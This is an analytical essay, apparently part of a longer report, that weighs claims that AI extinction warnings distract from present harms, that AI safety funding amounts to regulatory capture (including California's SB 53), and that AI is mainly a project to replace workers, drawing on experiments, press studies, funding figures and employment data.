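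Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The experiments used three measures: whether AI could cause an outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the changes in those ratings, with P values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

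| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

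Only one of the seven numbers is negative, showing a fall in concern of 0.42. It is also the largest change on the ten-point scale and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, so a supporter of the distraction argument could fairly cite it. But the third experiment repeated the measurement with more people and found no drop. Its result implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight fall in concern but not with one of 0.42.

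Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction and conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated. Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The data support that claim but not a much stronger one. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, calls the result "rather definitive" and says that the warnings seem clearly to have increased concern about immediate risks. Most of the changes in the table are increases, but only the first is statistically significant after the correction.

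The experiments can't show what months of coverage do to a country's agenda. Communication scholars say that the media set the agenda when they lead people to regard some issues as more important than others. This depends on scarcity, because a front page has room for only a few stories, and an editor who runs one about extinction may drop one about welfare software that wrongly accuses people of fraud. In the experiments, the extinction headlines didn't replace other stories, since the control group saw no headlines. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas a legislature that takes up one bill may have to postpone another. And they read five items in one sitting, with no repetition over months and no politicians or campaign groups reacting to the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly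 counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

### Press coverage

Existential risks appear in a small share of news articles about AI harms, which suggests that extinction has not crowded out other dangers in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language online news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms in the 16,312 articles that reported any. Of these articles, 50.6 percent covered societal risks, mainly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive people, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent, even though the category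 also included war after a loss of control. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent.

This is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's claim that present harms have dissolved into "background noise". He has a better case on the environment, which appeared in only 1.86 percent of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. The figures are limited because the researchers could use only articles outside paywalls and counted a front-page story the same as a short item, and the model's categories often differed from those of human coders. The data also end almost two years before the warnings of September 2026. Even with a small share of coverage, stories about extinction could displace stories about present harms. Detecting that would require checking whether stories about, say, biased software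 became rarer when stories about extinction became more common.

The same three researchers found a similar emphasis in a six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Left-leaning American outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, and right-leaning ones about malicious use. Newer work suggests that much of the gloom in North American coverage of AI has little to do with AI itself. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news from North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after controlling for the articles' overall negativity. North American stories on other subjects were even more negative. The study does not separate extinction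 from other dangers, so it doesn't show which dangers the articles warned about.

Counting topics also doesn't show whom journalists quote. Nielsen (2024), who then directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims about the future at face value. An article about job losses that quotes only AI executives would count as coverage of a present harm, but it would still fit O'Sullivan's complaint fairly well.

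### Money and lawmakers' time

Müller and Spielkamp's main evidence on money is that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that work on extinction risk has rich backers, but the money was diverted from present AI harms only if it would otherwise have been spent on them. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the global poor, so it is at least as plausible that the money would have gone to malaria nets as to research on biased algorithms.

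Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis by Grunewald, who asked late in 2023 whether present harms had lost attention or funding after that spring's extinction warnings. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen, and critics such as Emily Bender were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Most effects in a statistical model of the search data were too small to distinguish from zero, but greater interest in existential risk went with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave that group $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

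Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the extinction side, considers each of these strands of evidence weak but finds them somewhat persuasive together. The model leaves out other factors that could have affected the searches, and foundations take months to decide on grants, so a change of priorities in the spring might not have shown up by the autumn. The analysis is also three years old. It is evidence against an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms, which few people had predicted, but it provides little evidence about the slow movement of researchers towards better-funded subjects that O'Sullivan describes.

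Grunewald's evidence on governments is mixed too. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes, so they were still addressing present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report in which British lawmakers said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

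Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who answered the extinction statement on the day it appeared, has since given up the argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that they had studied individual opinion rather than the coalitions that lobby for policies, but said that the feared distraction had not occurred among those coalitions either. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. A blogger who quotes him thinks the harm runs the other way, because quarrels over AI "ethics" have made officials in Washington hostile to the word "safety" and so less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. A commenter on the blog post noted that Hoes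 and Gilardi's result does not show whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

### Extinction and jobs as rival concerns

People who make the distraction argument often assume that those who worry about extinction and those who worry about jobs care about different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some reason to doubt this. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the reasoning behind them, from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series with many technologists and scientists. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for where their reasoning first diverged.

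On extinction, 40.1 percent of these root disagreements were about causes and 25.7 percent were forecasts, while only 11.1 percent were about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8 percent of the root disagreements, causes 37.8 percent and values 6.7 percent. Most of that dispute is about whether new work will replace the old, as it did after earlier inventions. (Arguments about AI companions were different, with values playing a larger part.)

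So both disputes depend heavily on what AI will be able to do and whether society will adjust without help. Evidence that AI is improving faster than expected should make people more worried about both, even though the two concerns are presented as rivals. Someone who wants to know how soon AI will do most office work needs much of the same information as someone who wants to know how soon it could escape human control.

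However, the study never compares people who put extinction first with people who put jobs first, which is the comparison that matters most here. It compares optimists with pessimists on each topic. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on reducing a small chance of human extinction or on helping workers who are losing their jobs now. This disagreement about values is close to the one AlgorithmWatch has with the longtermists. When the study compares Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, half of their root disagreements are about values. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio thinks the losses call for an emergency plan even if people gain on average, and Altman does not. The study's sample is also narrow, since one host chose the guests, and the researchers analysed what people said, which may differ from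 what motivated them.

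## The argument that AI safety is a billionaires' lobby seeking favourable rules

In the autumn of 2025, David Sacks made two accusations that people often treat as one. He said that rich donors had manufactured the American public's fear of AI, and that Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. These accusations need different evidence, because donors could have frightened the public without any company gaining from it, and a company could profit from a law that most people have never heard of.

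### Where the billion dollars comes from

Sacks's November post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex" relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that work on extinction risk. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt counts hundreds of these groups and traces much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud in 2023. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt describes a movement run from the top down. Sacks went further and called its funding "propaganda money".

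In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's AI news, Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, excluding grants for nearer problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. She later wrote on X, in a post saved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, that neither this estimate nor another of $883 million included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it brought her totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

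The billion-dollar total combines grants with an endowment. Almost all of the institute's $665 million came from a single cryptocurrency gift from Buterin in 2021, which it can spend over many years. The grants paid for more than publicity, including technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The total therefore gives a reasonable idea of the wealth behind the field, but is a poor guide to how much anyone has spent on persuading the public.

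Critics have since produced larger numbers. Pirate Wires says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025. A New York Post column reposted on bubbles.town cites a report in which the Bull Moose Project says a network around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion. Totals like these probably include a lot of giving to global health, long one of the movement's main causes, so without a breakdown they are a poor guide to spending on AI.

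Nobody seriously disputes that the network exists. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, devote an academic chapter to it. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants the benefits of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told her that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate.

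### Advisers in Washington

The best-documented use of the money was to influence officials. In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, called this covert influence. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

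Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* quotes Bordelon's article at length. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. That month a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, sent several people a proposal to require companies to get a licence before building advanced systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, later joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Open Philanthropy responded that it did not choose Horizon's fellows or use the institute to promote particular policies.

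On the day the story came out, the left-wing broadcaster The Young Turks (TYT, 2023) told its viewers about a "billionaire-backed network" shaping AI policy. The right-wing Daily Caller News Foundation described the same foundation as left-wing.

Bordelon's reporting is good evidence that donors bought access to the people who write laws. It is much weaker evidence about public opinion, because a fellow in a Senate office talks to senators and their staff. A writer at Naked Capitalism had not seen much amplification of the killer-AI story outside Washington. She guessed that the big technology companies were too confident of their hold on policymakers to bother with mass messaging. If so, Sacks was mistaken about where the money went.

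### Whether the money explains public distrust

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so a better test would use countries that resemble the United States and have received less of this money. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports the same two percentages from an Ipsos survey, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Donors have funded some work in both of those countries, but the fellows and think tanks that Sacks and Weiss-Blatt complain about are mostly American, and the Dutch were still slightly more sceptical than the Americans.

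The timing also weakens Sacks's argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that campaigns aimed at the general public are new. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make reached 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. These campaigns may well change public opinion, but most of them came too late to explain the distrust Sacks complained about in November 2025.

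Weiss-Blatt's own research supports the same conclusion. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she collects old forum posts to show that leading effective altruists talked about global poverty in public while considering AI more important. In one from 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". People who donated for malaria nets could reasonably feel misled on learning this, but a movement that was keeping quiet about AI was not using it to frighten the public.

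The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. This was presumably not the result the group wanted. Participants in experiments publicised by the University of Zurich were also more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. Weiss-Blatt has come to a similar view, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's use of her work. A 2026 article of hers, listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC*, says that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate with the public".

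Janet Oganah, who makes videos about AI and jobs, told the Inquirer that about 70 percent of her followers are women, that many belong to the African diaspora, and that her followers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety movement. She said a wider group of people may be starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way".

Sacks could reply that the money works indirectly. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, describes fellowships from the Tarbell organisation, which receives money from Open Philanthropy and pays the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, NBC News, the Guardian and other outlets for up to two years. Newsrooms are a more plausible route to the public than a Senate office. Americans also seem to worry about things they have not experienced. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, respondents were more concerned about AI's effects on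 society than on themselves, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of that concern may come from the news, but little of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues examined was about existential risk, and people also hear about layoffs and cheating at school from their neighbours. The money has probably made some Americans more worried about extinction, but it explains little of their wider dislike of AI.

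### Baptists and bootleggers

The accusation against Anthropic applies an older argument about regulatory capture. A rule can favour large firms by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every company $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion loses 0.1 percent of it, while one with revenue of $10 million loses half and may have to close. The large company might therefore support the rule, since having fewer competitors could be worth more to it than the $5 million.

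The investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed an image that the economist Bruce Yandle had introduced forty years earlier. American Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the American banking reform of 2010, because the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 have grown much larger since.

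This is a better argument than the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch, because it can be right even if the Baptists are sincere and the danger is real. It still needs evidence about a particular rule. Banks may have grown after 2010 for reasons unrelated to the reform, and Andreessen doesn't show that they would have stayed smaller without it.

He also weakens the distinction by adding that anyone whose university or think tank pays them to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links to Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some dangers. By Andreessen's standard, the people on his own side are bootleggers too. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology start-ups, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, it backed a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that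 can spend without limit on elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reports that the group opposes tougher AI laws. Sacks has a similar problem. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* quotes a New York Times investigation which found that he had given technology friends "astonishing White House access" and helped to open the way for as much as $200 billion in new sales by companies such as the chip maker Nvidia. Because both sides have interests at stake, there is reason to examine the laws themselves.

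### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The next day Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* recounts the quarrel.

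Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a single federal standard, but that Congress was slow. He thought simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He compared them to food and medicine labels, and warned that without such rules AI might get the kind of restrictive regulation that nuclear power got.

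Sacks had some basis for saying that Anthropic was keeping state regulation alive. Earlier that year Amodei had urged the White House to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from making their own AI rules, and Congress did drop it. But "principally responsible" may overstate Anthropic's role. Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53, the law at the centre of the dispute, with support from labour and civil society organisations. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill only on 8 September, after an Assembly committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

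### Who has to comply with SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The bill defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

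| Developer | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Model above 10²⁶, revenue up to $500 million | Publish a short report with each new model; tell the state about critical safety incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
| Model above 10²⁶, revenue over $500 million | All of the above, plus: publish a safety framework and update it yearly; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; let staff report dangers anonymously |

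Very few start-ups train models of this size, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. That estimate assumes that a leading AI chip of 2025 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, at $2 an hour. Newer chips make training cheaper, so the threshold will apply to more companies over time. But a company above the threshold with revenue below $500 million mostly has to publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report an incident within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger).

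The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). On one reading, a small start-up that fine-tunes another company's very large model would become a frontier developer, even if it spent little on computing itself. It would then have the lighter duties, which are a nuisance but would be unlikely to put it out of business.

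For a large developer, the main cost is staff time. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the top group and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. The law includes a finding that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, so they were already doing much of what it requires.

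Lawmakers' amendments to the bill also count against Sacks's argument. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they satisfied opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removing a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluding models below the computing threshold. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted the lower revenue threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after these amendments, and Amodei told KQED that the narrowed version balanced safety and progress.

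The big companies also did not unite behind SB 53, which is evidence against the claim that it favoured them. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Some of these groups may not have had time to reconsider after the last changes.

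### What remains of the capture charge

Anthropic may still gain an advantage over its large rivals, because it already had a published safety policy and issued detailed reports on its models. Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* summarises the company's argument that the law would stop competitors from weakening their safety commitments to get ahead. Anthropic therefore openly wanted a rule that would burden its rivals more than itself. Those rivals are companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta, while nearly all the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending are exempt. A rule that favours a company already meeting its requirements can also benefit the public.

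The better objection is that later laws could harm start-ups. California lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that the state may then need more legislation. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions. Other states could pass their own laws with lower thresholds, and a start-up that had to follow a dozen different laws would face the fixed costs that the theory of capture describes. This is a reasonable argument for a single national standard, which Anthropic also says it wants, but it doesn't show that SB 53 harms start-ups now.

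Licensing would be a much clearer case of a rule that favours large companies. SB 53 lets anyone build a model and requires the largest companies to explain their precautions, whereas under licensing the government would decide who may build one. When Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt licensing in 2023, critics on the left made much the same complaint as Andreessen. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that licensing could lock in the advantages of existing technology giants. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that the rules would fall hardest on well-resourced companies. That may be true of the total cost, but a small firm's survival depends on the cost as a share of its revenue.

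The left's version differs from Sacks's mainly in what the companies are said to be avoiding. Sacks thinks fear leads to too much regulation. Naked Capitalism agrees with him that the fear keeps out "small fry", but also complains that it pushes bias and unreliable results off the agenda. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, leaves out the argument about small rivals. He compares AI companies to the American cigarette companies, which met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, escape regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks instead. On this account, they want fewer rules about present harms and would accept a law about future catastrophes in exchange.

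SB 53 fits this version somewhat better. It is a light law about catastrophic risk, and amendments made it lighter before it passed. But those concessions went to business groups that had objected to the bill, while the company that backed it was Anthropic, which talks most about catastrophe. The labour groups in the coalition evidently did not think the bill was a trick to keep their concerns off the agenda.

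Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, makes a milder complaint from inside the safety movement. He told the Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help the companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. This danger is real, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. The result would be laws that are too lenient on both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

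## The argument that AI is an owners' project to replace workers

Regulatory capture is a quarrel about which companies gain from a rule. Many socialists and trade unionists care less about which AI company wins than about the product all of them hope to sell, which is a substitute for paid workers. Their argument works whether or not the executives sincerely fear extinction. It has three premises and a conclusion:

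1. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most paid work.
2. Owners gain when labour becomes cheaper or unnecessary.
3. Workers then lose income and bargaining power.
4. So the main risk from AI lies in who owns and controls it.

### A machine that produces labour

The companies supply the best evidence for the first premise. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to trying to build AGI, which the charter defines by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders quotes the charter and Dario Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans".

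Garrison Lovely builds his book *Obsolete* on the same definition. In a post announcing it, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he asks readers to think of AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" rather than as a new kind of brain. Owners have long been able to replace some labour with capital, as when a farmer buys a tractor, but they still needed someone to drive it. AGI as Lovely describes it would remove that need too, and he calls the attempt to build it "an inequality engine".

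OpenAI promises to share the benefits of AGI, but it could keep that promise and still aim to build systems that do most people's jobs. Its charter rules out uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and the company says in *Built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold that power. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), Sam Altman's newer principles deal more with present problems and less with AGI. A better objection to the replacement argument is that a system can outperform people at a job without replacing them, for example because it costs more to run than a salary or because customers prefer a human.

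On the second premise, Lovely argues that owners want more than lower costs. An excerpt from the book, published in Jacobin as *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), cites Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines. Babbage also recommended watching workers closely and dividing their work into standard, measurable tasks, and he valued machinery as a check "against the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". A worker whom a machine could replace is in a poor position to ask for a rise, even if the employer never buys the machine.

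Economists have argued since the Luddites over whether workers as a whole lose when machines replace some of them. Nuno Teles reviews the debate in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026). According to what Marx called compensation theory, a labour-saving machine lowers prices, customers spend what they save on other things, and the displaced workers find jobs making those things or making the machines. Marx replied that machine-making alone could not absorb them all, because nobody would have a reason to buy a machine that took as much labour to build as it replaced. But he accepted that new jobs might appear elsewhere, in public works or domestic service. Teles thinks the rush to build data centres is "arguably creating more jobs than it is destroying".

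This kind of compensation happens only if displaced people can do something that machines can't do more cheaply. Lovely's machine could do most of the new jobs too. The full argument therefore depends on AI becoming about as general as human workers, which AI safety researchers also forecast. Someone who expects AI to remain a limited tool can still make a weaker argument about wages and working conditions.

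The argument reaches its conclusion by claiming that the same AI systems could shorten everyone's working week if different people owned them. Reform and Revolution's *AI Replacement Theory* (2026), a socialist article, recalls Amodei's suggestion that future generations might work only 15 to 20 hours a week, and replies that under capitalism the workers AI replaces will become unemployed instead. This is a good reason to care about ownership, but it makes ownership the main risk only if the owners, whoever they are, can keep control of the systems. Sanders treats loss of human control as a separate danger, and Lovely wants to stop the whole project of replacing people rather than only change its owners.

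### Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million jobs

The best-known estimate in this debate is that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, roughly six in ten, within ten years. It comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Sanders released the report on 6 October 2025.

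They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a federal catalogue of what people do at work. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether machines could automate each task within ten years fully, partially, with a human involved, or not at all. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people who held the job in 2023 and added up the results. The percentage for fast food and counter workers was 89, which added 3.3 million jobs to the total.

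The weakest step is converting tasks into jobs. If machines could do 40 percent of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ 40 percent fewer nurses, but it might also keep them all and give patients more attention, or treat more patients because care had become cheaper. The staff's method allows only for the first outcome. It also leaves out what the machines would cost, whether the law would allow them, and any new jobs. The ratings are a chatbot's guesses about the next decade, and some look strange. The model predicted that 40 percent of home health aides would lose their jobs, which would require robots that can wash and dress people, and that teaching assistants would lose a larger share of their jobs than software developers.

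The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the 97 million figure "one potential future". The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, attributes the figure to "a ChatGPT-based model" but leaves out these caveats. The figure is at best a rough guess at how much of today's work machines might be able to do, and a poor forecast of unemployment.

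Companies' statements to their investors are better evidence. JPMorgan Chase expected the headcount of its operations staff to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, promised to cut its customers' driver costs by 24 to 40 percent. Kodiak, a rival, listed the rise in drivers' wages since 2014 under "the problem".

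The staff were less careful with some other companies. In their summary, they quoted UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls", alongside its plans to cut 30,000 workers. The full sentence ends "to the best resource", so the company was talking about routing calls rather than answering them. The staff also put Amazon's 27,000 layoffs since 2022 beside its chief executive's prediction that AI would shrink its corporate workforce, but that prediction doesn't show that AI caused any of those layoffs.

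The staff's proposed remedies included a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a doubling of union membership. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock and let them elect at least 45 percent of the board.

### What the unions want

American union leaders mostly share Sanders's diagnosis. Several spoke at a joint press conference in the spring of 2026, which Shapero covered for The Hill in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called AI "a worker's issue" and described a race to advance it without protections for people as "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers compared the industry's promises to those that politicians and businesses made for NAFTA, the 1990s trade deal that many Americans blame for the loss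 of factory jobs. "We will not be made an adjunct to the tool of AI," he said. Becky Pringle, who leads the National Education Association, said that robots cannot replace human teachers.

Union contracts are more modest than the speeches. According to the Senate staff, dockworkers on both coasts negotiated protections against replacement by machines. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won limits on using its members' work in commercials to train generative AI. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the Communications Workers of America got a commitment to use AI in ways that help workers "without causing workers harm". None of these agreements depends on whether AGI is near. A writer in New Labor Forum, a labour movement journal, argues that unions that ignore talk of technological progress can bargain over the tools employers are using now, instead of debating a speculative future.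 But only 9 percent of American workers belonged to a union in 2024, so most have no such contract.

### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence supports one part of the third premise and counts against another. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by "AI exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

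| Group | Approximate change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen 11 percent, while employment of others their age has grown 10 percent. That leaves it about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, up from a shortfall of 15 percent a year earlier. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and the declines are in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

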